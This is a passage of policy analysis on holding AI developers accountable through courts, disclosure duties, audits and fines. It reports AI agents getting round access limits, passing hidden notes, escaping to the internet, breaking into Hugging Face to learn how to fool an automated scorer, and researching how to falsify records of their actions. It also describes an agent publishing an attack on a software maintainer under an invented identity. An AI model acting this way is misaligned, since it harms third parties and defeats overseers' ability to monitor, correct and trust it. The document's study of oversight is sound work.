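One small comparison also suggests that firms are not unusually closed to outsiders. In 2003 the One World Trust, a research group, rated six firms, seven non-governmental organisations and five multilateral organisations on matters such as access to information and complaints procedures. According to Grant and Keohane, it found no significant difference between the three groups. But a sample of eighteen organisations could have missed a moderate difference, and it included no states.

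### Courts, assets and voters

A firm can be easier to punish than a state because it lacks sovereign immunity, the rule that nobody may sue a government without its consent. Since 1946 the United States has consented to many suits over its officials' negligence, but Congress excluded claims arising in foreign countries or from combat in wartime. Contractors have less protection. Three Iraqis formerly held at Abu Ghraib prison sued CACI, which had supplied interrogators there. In November 2024, after sixteen years of litigation, a jury awarded them $42 million, and CACI appealed.

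If a company refuses to pay, a court can also order the seizure of its money or property, whereas nobody could make the United States pay Nicaragua. A single injured person can sue without persuading a majority of voters or even living in the country, so a court may be more useful than an election for foreigners and unpopular minorities.

Voters can also sanction a firm through the state. They elect legislators who can ban a product, and governments appoint regulators and prosecutors who can act against its maker. But voters must first press the government to act, and the government must then do so. Voters who have little control over their government will therefore have even less control over the firms it regulates. For example, if voters press for action over half of a firm's abuses and the government gives in half of the time, only a quarter of the abuses lead to a sanction this way.

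### How firms can avoid sanctions

Unlike an election, incorporation does not give an organization a public mandate. In Delaware, where many American companies are registered, founders file a certificate and pay a fee, and they may describe the company's purpose as any lawful activity. No later vote renews the registration. The public has not entrusted the firm with a task, so under the delegation model the public cannot accuse the firm of betraying one. This difference bears on whether unelected power is rightful, but it does not prevent a court from punishing a firm.

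A firm may also threaten to leave a jurisdiction. In May 2023 OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the company might stop operating in the European Union if it could not comply with the planned AI Act, but two days later he said it had no plans to leave. Such threats are hard to carry out, because a firm that leaves loses its customers there, and one that only moves its headquarters must still obey the law wherever it sells.

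Lobbying is probably more useful to a firm than leaving a market, since it can change the rules while the firm keeps its business there. In 2024 OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed SB 1047, a California bill that would have required developers of the largest models to guard against catastrophic harm and let the state's attorney general sue those that did not. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill, objecting that it regulated models by their size and cost regardless of how risky their use was, so it is hard to tell how much the lobbying mattered.

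Shareholders will not necessarily restrain the firm, since they may profit from harm to outsiders. If a release earns $100 million and does $300 million of damage to other people, the owners still gain unless someone makes the firm pay more than $100 million.

A government may also hesitate to punish a firm it depends on. Governments now buy AI models for defence and administration, and some fear that restricting developers would help rival countries. The United States similarly depended on private security firms in Iraq.

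### Private guards in Baghdad

Companies that supply armed guards use force, as governments do, but are private, like AI firms. On 16 September 2007, guards from Blackwater, a security firm under contract to the US State Department, opened fire in Nisour Square, a traffic circle in Baghdad. The D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court, described the shooting in *United States of America v. Nicholas Abram Slatten* (2017). The shift leader had taken the team to the square against orders. After a bullet struck the driver of a white car, two Iraqi policemen signalled to the guards to stop shooting. The car rolled forward, and the guards fired heavily into it and then at people trying to escape. They killed 14 unarmed civilians and wounded at least 17, according to UN News (2020), although early reports put the dead at 17.

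Guards clearly may not shoot civilians who pose no threat, but it was much less clear who had the right to judge the guards. The American-led occupation had given contractors immunity from Iraqi courts for acts within the scope of their contracts. Only the country that had sent them could waive that immunity, according to guidance from the U.S. Department of Defense (2004).

American law had a gap too. An act of 2000 let prosecutors charge civilians who committed crimes abroad while working for the Defense Department or its contractors. Congress extended it to contractors of any federal agency in 2004, after contractors hired through another department had committed offences at Abu Ghraib. But the extension applied only to the extent that their employment supported the Defense Department's mission. Blackwater's guards, who protected diplomats, argued that the law did not apply to them. The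 D.C. Circuit disagreed, partly because their work had freed soldiers from escort duty so they could help rebuild Iraq.

The State Department had meanwhile made the guards harder to prosecute. It required them to give statements soon after the shooting and offered them limited immunity during the investigation, as PBS (2007) reported. In 2009 a judge dismissed the charges because grand jury witnesses had relied on the compelled statements. An appeals court revived the case in 2011, and new prosecutors started again.

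In October 2014 a jury convicted Nicholas Slatten of murder and three other guards of manslaughter and related crimes. Three years later the D.C. Circuit ordered a new trial for Slatten and ruled that the others' mandatory thirty-year terms were unconstitutionally harsh. Slatten received a life sentence after his retrial, and in September 2019 a judge sentenced the others to between twelve and a half and fifteen years. "We hold our Armed Forces and our contractors accountable for their actions," he said, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Former Blackwater Employee RE-Sentenced for Fatal 2007 Shooting at Nisur Square* (2019).

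President Donald Trump pardoned all four men on 22 December 2020. PBS reported that supporters had lobbied for the pardons, arguing that the punishment was excessive. UN experts said that the pardons broke American obligations under international law. But the president needed no consent from victims or prosecutors, and American law allows no appeal, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Presidential Pardons*. The pardons cut accountability short, but the guards had already spent years in prison and the trials had established much of what happened.

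Prosecutors did not charge Blackwater itself over the shooting, and the firm later changed its name to Xe Services and then to Academi. Iraq revoked the firm's operating licence and negotiated an end to the contractors' immunity, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Private Security Contractors in Iraq and Afghanistan*. Because Blackwater needed Iraq's permission to operate there, Iraq could act against the firm long before an American jury convicted any of the guards. Countries that import AI models have similar leverage over developers that want access to their markets.

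### The Montreux Document

A year after the shooting, seventeen states agreed on the Montreux Document, which sets out how existing international law applies to private military and security companies. Switzerland and the International Committee of the Red Cross had started the process in 2006. The document lists separate obligations for the state that hires a company, the state where it operates and the state where it is based, and recommends practices such as licensing. According to the Swiss Federal Department of Foreign Affairs' *The Montreux Document*, 61 states and three international organisations now support it.

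*The Montreux Document on Private Military and Security Companies* (ICRC, 2009) makes it harder for a state to claim that a contractor is another party's responsibility. But by its own terms it is not legally binding, and it provides no new sanction. In Blackwater's case, the United States was both the customer and the home state, so the government best placed to punish the firm also relied on it. Several frontier AI developers are in the same position.

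A UN working group drafted a stricter convention that would forbid states from outsourcing their fundamental functions. A committee of up to fourteen experts would review reports from member states, according to the Congressional Research Service, but punishment would still depend on national law. The working group was still asking for stronger global rules after the 2014 Blackwater convictions (UN News, *Blackwater convictions spotlight need for treaty on private security*, 2014).

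### The gun makers' shield

Unlike Blackwater, whose own employees fired the shots, a gun maker usually does not employ the people who do harm with its products. An AI developer is in much the same position when a customer uses its model to commit a crime. In 2005 the US Congress passed the Protection of Lawful Commerce in Arms Act, which bars most civil suits against gun makers and dealers over crimes that other people commit with their guns. Supporters argued that the maker of a lawful product should not be liable for a criminal's choice. They also accused cities of using lawsuits to impose restrictions that legislatures had rejected. Critics reply that the act gives firms less reason to market and distribute guns carefully.

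The shield has exceptions, including one for some defective guns and one for firms that cause the harm by knowingly breaking a law on sales or marketing. Families of people killed at Sandy Hook Elementary School in 2012 used the marketing exception to sue Remington, which had made the rifle, and settled for $73 million in 2022. Remington had gone bankrupt, and its insurers paid.

Mexico was less successful when it sued American gun makers over weapons that traffickers had smuggled to drug cartels. In 2025 the US Supreme Court unanimously ruled that the act barred the suit because Mexico had not plausibly alleged that the makers had aided illegal sales. Mexicans cannot vote in American elections, so a court was one of the few places where they could have challenged the firms directly.

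States have immunity by right, but Blackwater and the gun makers relied on a government to protect them. Congress had extended the law under which the Blackwater guards were tried, but a president then pardoned them. Congress blocked most claims against the gun makers before a court could judge them. AI developers would also need public officials to grant them protection. This makes them easier to punish than states in principle, but it also gives them a strong reason to lobby.

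### The problem of many hands

A court willing to punish someone must still decide whom, which is hard when many people contributed to the harm. The political theorist Dennis Thompson named this the problem of many hands in a 1980 article, *Moral Responsibility of Public Officials*. Like Bovens, he preferred to judge people by their own part in the harm. He proposed asking whether each official's acts or omissions contributed to the result, and whether ignorance or compulsion excused the official.

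The Nisour Square jury judged each guard in roughly this way. It convicted Paul Slough of thirteen counts of voluntary manslaughter, Evan Liberty of eight and Dustin Heard of six. But who had fired first remained in dispute. Slatten won a retrial because the original judge had refused to try him separately. At a separate trial, the jury could have heard that another guard said soon after the attack that he, not Slatten, had fired the first shots. The managers who hired and supervised the guards were not on trial.

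A harmful AI model may have many more contributors. Some employees choose its training data, others test it, and executives approve its release. Another company may then adapt it for customers, who decide what to use it for. *No One to Blame* (Nguyen, Späthe and colleagues, 2026) lists this problem of "many hands" as one of four familiar barriers to accountability for AI, along with blaming bugs, scapegoating, and claiming the benefits of a system while disclaiming responsibility for its harms. Even a court that punishes firms rather than their staff may have to divide the blame among the developer, the company that adapted the model and the customer.

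### When an AI agent does the harm

An AI agent carries out multi-step tasks with little human supervision. *A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood* (Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues, 2025) explains that when an ordinary tool causes harm, people usually blame the user if the tool worked as specified and the maker if it did not. This rule is difficult to apply to an agent if no user chose the harmful act and nobody can point to a fault by the maker.

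Punishing an AI agent itself would achieve little. Nguyen and colleagues point out that nobody can sue it, imprison it or make it feel remorse. Its operator can retrain it or switch it off, which may prevent a repeat. But a penalty deters only someone who expects a loss and wants to avoid it, which in practice means the people or firms behind the agent.

Sometimes nobody can identify whom to hold accountable. Nguyen and colleagues examine an incident involving OpenClaw, an open-source program for running AI agents. After a volunteer who maintained a software project rejected an agent's proposed change to the code, the agent published an attack on him. It used an invented human identity, and its operator could not be identified. The researchers had compiled twenty conditions that can make accountability unachievable, drawing on 15 papers and 27 interviews with AI professionals, and they found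 seventeen of them in this case.

The case was chosen as an illustration, so the count does not show how common such incidents are. Anyone can run OpenClaw, whereas an agent on a frontier developer's own servers can usually be traced to that firm. Lawmakers could also change the conditions, for instance by requiring every agent to have a registered owner.

Leibo and colleagues, most of whom work at Google DeepMind, doubt that registration would be enough. An owner may die or hide behind a shell company, and an owner the court does find may argue that he didn't control or foresee what the agent did. They draw on maritime law, under which a court can seize a ship and sell it to pay a claim when its owner is out of reach. A court could similarly seize an agent's money or stop its software. They also propose that agents carry insurance or hold money in advance to cover damage. They cite as a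 precedent the Roman *peculium*, a fund that slave owners gave slaves to do business on the owners' behalf. The fund also capped the owners' liability.

Such a cap could leave victims worse off. If an agent with a fund of $1 million causes $10 million of damage, its victims lose $9 million unless someone else has to pay. A developer might then save money by giving risky work to agents with small funds. Seizing an agent's assets may not stop it, because, as Leibo and colleagues acknowledge, it could copy itself and acquire new credentials. The fund would still help victims when nobody can find the agent's owner, but when a known developer runs the agent, the fund would help them only if the developer remained liable for the rest of the damage.

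## Making developers disclose and explain

Nobody can hold a developer to account for harm until someone knows the developer caused it. On 16 July 2026 Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets, announced that an AI agent had broken into its systems. KQED reported that the attacker had carried out more than 17,000 automated actions, but Hugging Face did not name a culprit. Four days later OpenAI worked out that its own agents were probably responsible. Until then, no court, regulator or customer had any reason to act against OpenAI over the attack.

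Missing information also limits what tougher enforcement can achieve. In the model of elections, q was the probability that voters detect and punish an abuse. If outsiders learn of one abuse in five and punish half of those, q is one in ten. Punishing every abuse they learn of would raise q to one in five, but raising it further would require better information.

### Patrols and alarms

In *Congressional Oversight Overlooked* (1984), the political scientists Mathew McCubbins and Thomas Schwartz distinguished two ways for a legislature to oversee government agencies. In "police patrol" oversight, it inspects a sample of an agency's work on its own initiative, looking for violations. In "fire alarm" oversight, it gives citizens and interest groups the means to complain, and steps in when they do. McCubbins and Schwartz argued that Congress sensibly preferred fire alarms, and that critics were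 wrong to say it had neglected oversight. Patrols use up time on conduct nobody objects to and still miss violations outside the sample. With alarms, other people do most of the searching, and legislators get credit for helping those who complain.

Alarms depend on someone outside the agency noticing the harm. They work fairly well for a public chatbot, because its users can see and report bad answers, but badly for models still in training or testing, because often only the developer's staff can see what those models do. Hugging Face could raise an alarm because the agents had reached its systems, but by then they had been misbehaving inside OpenAI for two months.

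### What OpenAI knew, and when

OpenAI's technical report, published on 26 August 2026, is the fullest account of those months. The agents were meant to be isolated from one another and, in the cybersecurity tests, from the internet.

| Date in 2026 | What happened | Who knew |
|---|---|---|
| 8–13 May | Agents in training tried to get around limits on their access and began leaving one another notes in an internal software service | OpenAI mentions no staff who noticed at the time |
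| About 26 May | Agents reached the internet without permission | An internal team saw some of the access and the messages |
| 26–27 June | Agents in a cybersecurity test took control of the service | Responders traced an alert to the test, and on-call staff advised that it need not stop |
| 4–6 July | Heavy agent activity made the service crash | Responders found the takeover and shut the service down, but the leaders in charge of incidents did not grasp the role of the messages |
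| 7–8 July | OpenAI resumed cybersecurity tests, and agents got online again | OpenAI's monitoring did not alert the researchers |
| 11–13 July | Agents broke into Hugging Face | OpenAI did not know |
| 16–17 July | Hugging Face announced the attack, and OpenAI contacted it as a customer worried about its own data | Hugging Face knew of the attack, but OpenAI had not connected it with its agents |
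| 19–20 July | A new alert led OpenAI to investigate and contact Hugging Face again | Both companies saw that they were probably investigating the same attack |
| 21 July | OpenAI announced its part in the attack | The public |

OpenAI made the connection partly by accident. Willison (2026) recounts in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* that OpenAI asked Hugging Face to cancel some stolen credentials and learned that Hugging Face had already done so. Both companies had found the same credentials from opposite ends of the attack.

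OpenAI concedes that some early signals could have led it to respond sooner. The timeline also suggests that its main problem was not a lack of data. Some staff saw agents exchanging messages in May, and others saw this on 27 June, but the leaders who handled the July crash did not understand the importance of these exchanges. This makes it hard to say when OpenAI as a company knew, which could matter legally. California requires developers to report a serious incident within 15 days of discovering it. If the on-call staff's findings of 27 June had counted as discovery of a reportable incident, the deadline would have been 12 July, in the middle of the attack. Counting from 20 July would have moved the deadline to 4 August.

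OpenAI also let outsiders study the attack. Two researchers from METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, and one from Redwood Research, which works on AI safety, reported their findings on the same day. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) found that roughly 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 of them had joined the attack. It also found that the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the automated scorer worked so that they could fool it. Early reports said the agents were stealing the answers to their test, but they could already produce those answers. Some had researched ways to falsify the records of their own actions.

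### Disclosure by duty or by choice

Almost everything the public knows about OpenAI's part in the attack comes from what OpenAI chose to release. The attack fell outside California's disclosure rules, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*, and OpenAI revealed it voluntarily. OpenAI also had no evident duty to give its talk at a security conference on 5 August, publish its technical report or invite METR.

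OpenAI's decision to disclose was less voluntary than it looks, because Hugging Face's own investigation had already turned up the name of an OpenAI server. If OpenAI had kept quiet, Hugging Face might well have identified it within days. Developers can avoid disclosure much more easily when no victim is investigating. In September, according to Mission Local, Reuters linked OpenAI to a May incident that the company had not disclosed, in which agents hijacked a German website.

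A firm that discloses voluntarily can choose what to leave out. *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (Forlini, 2026) noted that OpenAI's report omitted the instructions its researchers had given the agents. Those instructions would help outsiders judge whether the agents acted under unusual pressure or might do the same in ordinary use.

However, one developer's voluntary disclosure can prompt another's. After OpenAI's announcement, Anthropic searched about 141,000 records of its own tests and found three cases, later four, in which its models had gained unauthorised access to real organisations' systems. Anthropic already had these records but might not have searched them without OpenAI's example. A duty to report known incidents would not have revealed these cases sooner, because Anthropic apparently did not know about them.

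### What authorities can demand

Several governments can now compel developers to provide information, but they ask for different things.

| Source of the duty | Who must provide information | What they must provide |
|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | Frontier developers, with more duties for large ones | Published safety frameworks, incident reports and confidential summaries of internal risk assessments |
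| New York's RAISE Act, from January 2027 | Large frontier developers | Published safety frameworks and incident reports |
| Illinois's SB 315 | Large frontier developers | Incident reports and, from 2028, outside audits |
| EU AI Act | Providers of general-purpose models sold in the EU | Documents, answers to questions and access to models |
| US Federal Trade Commission | Firms it is investigating | Documents and testimony |

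California's law, which Governor Newsom signed in September 2025, relies heavily on publication. Large developers must publish a framework describing how they manage catastrophic risks, meaning those that could cause more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage. A California State Assembly committee analysis noted that the bill set no particular standard for these disclosures and only required developers to explain whether and how they manage such risks. Each developer therefore writes much of the standard that others will use to judge it.

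Published commitments still give critics something to check a firm's conduct against. In *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases*, Forlini (2026) reports that the Midas Project, a watchdog group, complained that OpenAI had not published risk assessments it had committed to, including assessments of the danger of losing control of a model. If the group is right, the attorney general could seek a penalty. But outsiders cannot easily tell whether a firm is following the parts of its framework that cover work it does in private. In August, Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the Assembly's privacy committee, said it was unclear whether anyone was complying with SB 53.

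The duty to report incidents is narrow. O'Melveny, a law firm, lists four kinds of "critical safety incident", and three require actual harm, such as an injury or a catastrophe. The fourth covers a model that deceives its developer to escape control or monitoring. Arnold and Llerena (2026), in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, explain that this deception must happen outside a test designed to elicit it and must show a materially greater risk of catastrophe. They thought the Hugging Face attack might meet some of these conditions but doubted that it showed the required increase in risk. New York and Illinois define a critical safety incident in the same words.

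At an Assembly hearing on 10 August, an official of the state's Office of Emergency Services, which receives the reports, said that the attack "did not meet the threshold". Sixteen days later, Wijk and colleagues published evidence that agents had tried to falsify records. That evidence bears directly on whether the agents used deception, which Arnold and Llerena couldn't tell from public reports in July. Even with this evidence, California might have reached the same conclusion because of the condition about catastrophic risk. But a government shouldn't need an investigation's results to decide whether a firm must tell it that something happened.

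Even a compulsory report would have contained little. According to Arnold and Llerena, state laws require not much more than the date and a brief summary. California publishes only an anonymised annual account, starting in 2027. Large developers must also send summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use of their models to the state, but the law lets only officials who need these summaries see them. This restriction protects trade secrets and details that could help attackers, but voters and customers then depend on what officials do with the information.

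A spokesperson for the Office of Emergency Services said the law was never meant to cover every cybersecurity incident at an AI company. There is a case for limiting the duty to report, because reports take time when a firm should be containing the damage, and too many minor ones could make the serious ones harder to spot. A duty that starts when a firm discovers an incident may also give the firm a reason not to look for incidents. Arnold and Llerena suggest brief reports for a wide range of incidents, fuller reports only for the worst, and regular reports on unreleased models whether or not anything has gone wrong. The regular reports would weaken the incentive not to look, provided that the law also sets a minimum standard for the underlying tests.

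In August, OpenAI itself called for amendments to SB 53 to "expand safeguards" (Chen, 2026, *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*). It wanted the law to cover models in training and evaluation, the stages at which its own agents had escaped. This change would give the state information it now lacks and require OpenAI's competitors to disclose the kind of information OpenAI had disclosed voluntarily.

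*Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report on implementing California's SB 53, describes the law as a way to gather evidence for later policy. Under the approach it describes, developers choose their own safety practices and disclose the evidence behind them, while public bodies check their claims. So far, California has done more to set up disclosure than to set up checks. The report recommends strengthening the state's capacity for evaluation and making sure it receives enough information on serious incidents.

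New York's law will set a shorter deadline than California's, at 72 hours. The European Union's AI Act goes further by letting officials ask questions of their own. The European Commission's AI Office can request documents from a provider and, if they are not enough, evaluate the model or appoint independent experts to do so. It gained its enforcement powers on 2 August 2026 and sent requests to developers that month and in October. These powers apply to American firms that sell their models in Europe, and a firm that gives false answers risks a fine. But officials must keep trade secrets confidential, so the public may learn little from the answers.

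The EU's rules on incidents may also fit cases like the Hugging Face attack better. Developers who sign the voluntary code of practice that accompanies the Act agree to report a serious cybersecurity breach involving their model within five days, even if no one is injured. It is less clear how far this covers a model that a developer uses only internally. Such a model carried out most of the attack, although OpenAI's released GPT-5.6 Sol was also involved.

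In the United States, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can investigate firms that mislead consumers, whatever the size of the harm. In October it sent civil subpoenas to OpenAI and Anthropic. According to Engadget's *FTC subpoenas OpenAI and Anthropic following safety failures*, the agency wanted documents on security incidents and safeguards, as well as marketing material and statements about privacy. An unnamed source said it also planned to question top executives and send demands to other companies. With the marketing material, the FTC can compare what a firm told its customers with the firm's own records. But a developer that never promised to contain its unreleased models may not have deceived any consumers when they escape, so the FTC would need to show on other grounds that the lapse was an unfair practice.

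California's attorney general has also announced an investigation into the attack on Hugging Face, and he can subpoena records. Members of Congress asked OpenAI for key records but had little success, according to Mission Local. Unless a committee issues a subpoena, a firm can ignore such a request without legal penalty.

### Protecting staff who report

Staff can report a problem long before outsiders notice it. On 27 June OpenAI's responders knew more about the agents' behaviour than any government did. An employee who disagreed with the decision to let the test continue could have told a regulator, but might have lost their job or been sued for revealing secrets.

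SB 53 forbids developers to retaliate against employees who report certain dangers to the authorities or to managers who can deal with them. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal channel and tell the employee what they are doing about the report. The protection covers only staff whose job is to assess or manage the risk of critical safety incidents, so an engineer on another team who finds a problem may have to rely on California's general whistleblower law. The employee must also have reasonable cause to believe either that the firm has broken SB 53 or that its work poses a specific and substantial danger arising from a catastrophic risk. OpenAI's responders might have struggled to show that in June, when the agents appeared to be disrupting only an internal service.

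European law protects people who report breaches of the AI Act, and the AI Office has opened a channel for anonymous tips. Neither helps much if the conduct is dangerous but lawful. Private contracts can also discourage disclosure. Until May 2024, OpenAI asked departing employees to sign agreements not to criticise the company, and those who refused risked losing shares they had already earned. OpenAI dropped the practice after journalists exposed it.

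Whistleblowers can tell a regulator where to look, but they often see only part of what happened, and some are mistaken or have a grievance. The regulator therefore needs the power to inspect a firm's records, so that it can confirm a report or clear the firm.

### Explanation without a penalty

A public hearing can make a powerful organisation explain itself without imposing any penalty beyond embarrassment. An Australian parliamentary hearing on the breach of a portal for Medicare, the country's public health insurance scheme, produced an explanation but apparently no penalty.

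Australian law helps explain the gap. Either house of parliament can fine a witness who refuses to answer or misleads a committee, or imprison them for up to six months. It cannot use that power to punish the failure the committee is investigating, which is a matter for regulators and courts. Parliamentary privilege also prevents a court from relying on the truth of what witnesses told the committee, so a regulator has to collect the evidence again.

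The Blackwater prosecutors faced a more serious version of this problem, since the guards' compelled statements nearly made the case collapse. American companies, unlike individuals, have no right to withhold records that incriminate them, so regulators can more safely demand documents from a developer than statements from its engineers. A hearing can still be worth holding even if no penalty follows, provided it exposes a gap in the law or persuades a regulator to investigate. California's hearing on 10 August exposed such a gap by putting on record that the state's reporting duty did not cover the attack.

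### Auditors and embedded evaluators

Legislators and regulators often lack the expertise to judge what a developer tells them, and independent auditors could do part of that work. In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) define an audit as an outside check, using secure access to non-public information, of whether a developer's safety and security claims are true and its practices meet relevant standards. They want auditors to examine the whole organisation, including how it makes safety decisions, and not only its finished models. An audit of this kind is a form of police-patrol oversight, and it could have found the agents' messages before anyone outside OpenAI was hurt.

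Brundage and colleagues propose four levels of assurance. At the lowest, which they consider the best of current practice, auditors rely heavily on what the company tells them. At the second, which they recommend as a near-term goal for the leading developers, auditors have more access and examine more of the company. The top two levels are not yet feasible, but at the highest, auditors could rule out significant deception by the company. Several contributors work for organisations that assess AI models and would gain business from more audits, though they also know from experience what access the work requires.

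The METR investigation shows how much access matters. The researchers planned to spend two days at OpenAI. On their first two visits they worked with about 285 records of individual agents' actions and reasoning, and pointed out that this was incomplete. OpenAI invited them back and supplied more, bringing the total to about 1,300 over six days, which they say greatly strengthened their report. But they could not collect data from OpenAI's systems themselves or question the main model involved. There was also far too much material to read, so they delegated most of the analysis to AI agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models that had taken part in the attack. They saw no sign that it lied to them, but admitted that they might not have noticed.

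The agreed terms also kept the investigators from examining the questions that matter most for accountability. OpenAI limited the investigation to 26 June to 13 July, which excluded the warnings in May. The researchers also agreed not to assess its safeguards, its own investigation or its plans to prevent a repeat. The researchers could therefore report what the agents did in detail, but very little about why staff let the tests continue. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) had to rely on OpenAI's own report for information about the missed warnings.

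METR took no fee for the work, though OpenAI gave the team free use of its models, worth about $400,000, for the analysis. The researchers wrote that METR depends on good relations with developers, which can also threaten its independence. They knew that a harsh report might discourage firms from inviting investigators in future, and said this affected some of their judgements about drafting and redaction, though they stood by their conclusions. An auditor with a legal right of entry would have less reason to worry about being invited back.

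Audits that the client pays for have a poor history in some industries. In 2000 the energy company Enron paid its auditor, Arthur Andersen, about $25 million for auditing and $27 million for other services. Enron collapsed in 2001 after years of misleading accounts that Andersen had approved. Congress responded by restricting the other services that auditors may sell to clients and by creating a board, funded by compulsory fees from public companies and brokers, to inspect audit firms. Brundage and colleagues recommend a similar body for AI auditors. They also recommend that auditors disclose financial ties and that people wait before moving between auditing and the AI industry. Such rules would be a burden in a field with so few experts. Since working on the Carnegie report, one contributor has joined Anthropic, one adviser OpenAI, and another contributor the California office that receives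 incident reports.

In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed his company to permanently giving outside evaluators the same kind of access as employees, and Sam Altman promised the same for OpenAI. Embedded evaluators could watch staff make decisions instead of reconstructing those decisions later from whatever records the company supplies. If an evaluator from outside the chain of command had been at OpenAI on 27 June, they might have asked why the test was still running.

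Access does not guarantee that evaluators will act on what they see. American regulators station examiners at the largest banks, including Wells Fargo, where staff opened large numbers of accounts without customers' permission. The federal agency responsible learned in 2010 of about 700 whistleblower complaints about the bank's sales practices, but did not fine the bank over those practices until 2016. The agency's own review later criticised its failure to follow up. Its examiners had legal authority and a public salary, which an evaluator working in a developer's offices by invitation lacks unless the arrangement provides them.

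*Who Can Say No?* (Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues, 2026) observes that when outside evaluators disagree with an AI developer, in most cases they can ask, warn or publish, but cannot stop anything. Even publishing may need the company's agreement. OpenAI could remove any non-public information from the METR report except the general scope and terms of the engagement. In return, the researchers could state at the top whether OpenAI had removed anything important that they could not describe in the text. They reported no such removal. This arrangement gave readers a useful way to learn of important omissions, but the company under investigation still made the final decision on what to publish.

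Financial auditors have more leverage than AI auditors because others must act on their objections. If an auditor resigns, a company listed in the United States has to announce it, and the securities regulator will not accept accounts that the auditor has rejected. An AI auditor's objection would carry similar weight if it triggered a report to a regulator, or if insurers and government customers insisted on a clean audit. California's SB 1047, which was vetoed, would have required annual outside audits. Its author, Senator Scott Wiener, left that requirement out of his later bill, SB 53, as part of a compromise.

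### What a useful answer contains

More information will not help much if developers answer in terms that nobody can check. Rosenbacke and colleagues propose that every developer state publicly who inside the organisation can stop a dangerous project, who outside it checks the decision, and what happens when AI builds AI faster than people can check it. They count an answer as checkable only if it contains

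- a named person who owns the decision,
- the date on which the arrangement took or will take effect,
- a number that someone else could measure, such as how many decisions changed after a challenge,
- a stop that the firm has used or has tested under independent observation, or an admission that it has done neither.

The fourth matters because a developer could satisfy the first three and still be unable to halt a test. A developer's claim that its safety team can halt any test is unproven until the team has halted one. But a large number of stops is not necessarily a good sign, because a firm that listens early should seldom need an emergency stop. Rosenbacke and colleagues therefore consider the number of decisions that changed after a challenge more informative.

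They also want firms to record each important decision before acting on it, including who objected and how the decision-maker replied. The public would see a summary naming the decision-maker, while an outside supervisor would read the full record and keep the objectors' names private. This would ease the problem of many hands, since investigators would no longer have to guess who approved what.

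Naming people risks scapegoating, because a firm could put a junior manager's name on a decision that senior executives had made inevitable. People who expect blame for any bad outcome may also avoid reasonable risks. Rosenbacke and colleagues compare such people to a surgeon who keeps his death rate down by refusing the sickest patients. They propose naming someone senior and judging the decision by what that person knew and how they treated warnings, not by how it turned out. They accept that a record alone provides only answerability.

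OpenAI's account of the Hugging Face attack would meet part of this standard. It gives precise dates and many figures, and it reports real stoppages, including a halt on 25 July to all training and use of the main model involved. It also discloses the embarrassing advice on 27 June that the test did not need to stop, which outsiders might never have discovered. But OpenAI attributes that advice only to "on-call response staff" and does not identify who decided to resume testing on 7 July. An investigator would need to know what those people had been told, whether anyone objected, and whether they had the authority to keep testing halted.

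## Fines and liability for harm

Naming the person who approved a dangerous test will do little to prevent the next one if nobody has to pay for the mistake. Legislators can set fines for breaches in advance by statute, and courts can award damages after an injury. In both cases, a developer has a financial reason to go ahead if it expects to gain more than it will pay.

### How large a fine has to be

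The economist Gary Becker set out the condition for deterrence in *Crime and Punishment* (1968). Suppose a firm gains G by breaking a rule, and the authorities catch it and impose a fine F with probability p. On average the breach costs the firm p times F, so the fine deters it only if

p · F ≥ G

The reasoning is the same as in the model of elections, with money in place of terms in office. If a developer gains $500 million from a breach and the authorities punish one such breach in four, the fine has to be at least $2 billion to deter the breach. If they punish one in ten, it has to be at least $5 billion. A fine that only takes back the gain is too small unless the authorities punish every breach.

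The formula assumes that the firm estimates p correctly and cares only about the average result. A smaller fine may be enough to deter a cautious firm, but no fine will deter one that is sure it won't be caught. Lost customers and bad publicity also add to the cost of a breach.

Becker pointed out that the authorities can raise either p or F, and that raising F is usually cheaper because it brings in money from fines, whereas raising p means paying for more investigation. For AI developers, legislators have capped F. The caps can be compared with a large developer's revenue using the accounts Anthropic published before selling shares to the public in November 2026. Its revenue was $4.59 billion in 2025, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO prospectus*. In the first nine months of 2026 it was $33.24 billion, including $16.96 billion in the third quarter, according to The Tech Portal's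 *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026). In the third quarter, Anthropic took in an average of $1 million about every eight minutes and $500 million in less than three days.

Revenue is not the same as gain, and Anthropic made an operating loss that quarter. One figure in its prospectus is closer to G than total revenue is. *Anthropic IPO* (Dina, 2026) reports Anthropic's estimate that 5 to 7 per cent of its revenue in those nine months came from customers who had broken its usage policy or terms. That is $1.7 billion to $2.3 billion. Breaking a company's terms isn't necessarily illegal, and Anthropic may have been unable to spot many of these customers in time. But the figure suggests how much revenue a developer might give up by policing its customers more strictly.

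### What the statutes allow

The main laws on frontier developers set very different ceilings.

| Law | Maximum fine | Who enforces it |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 101 | 3 per cent of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | The European Commission |
| California's SB 53 | $1 million per violation | The state attorney general, by suing |
| New York's RAISE Act, from January 2027 | $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for each later one | The state attorney general, by suing |

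*Article 101* of the EU AI Act allows the European Commission to fine a developer of general-purpose models that intentionally or negligently breaks the Act's rules, supplies misleading information or refuses access to a model. The Commission must first tell the developer its preliminary findings and hear the reply. The fine must be proportionate to the gravity and duration of the breach, so few breaches would justify the maximum. The Court of Justice can cancel, reduce or increase the fine.

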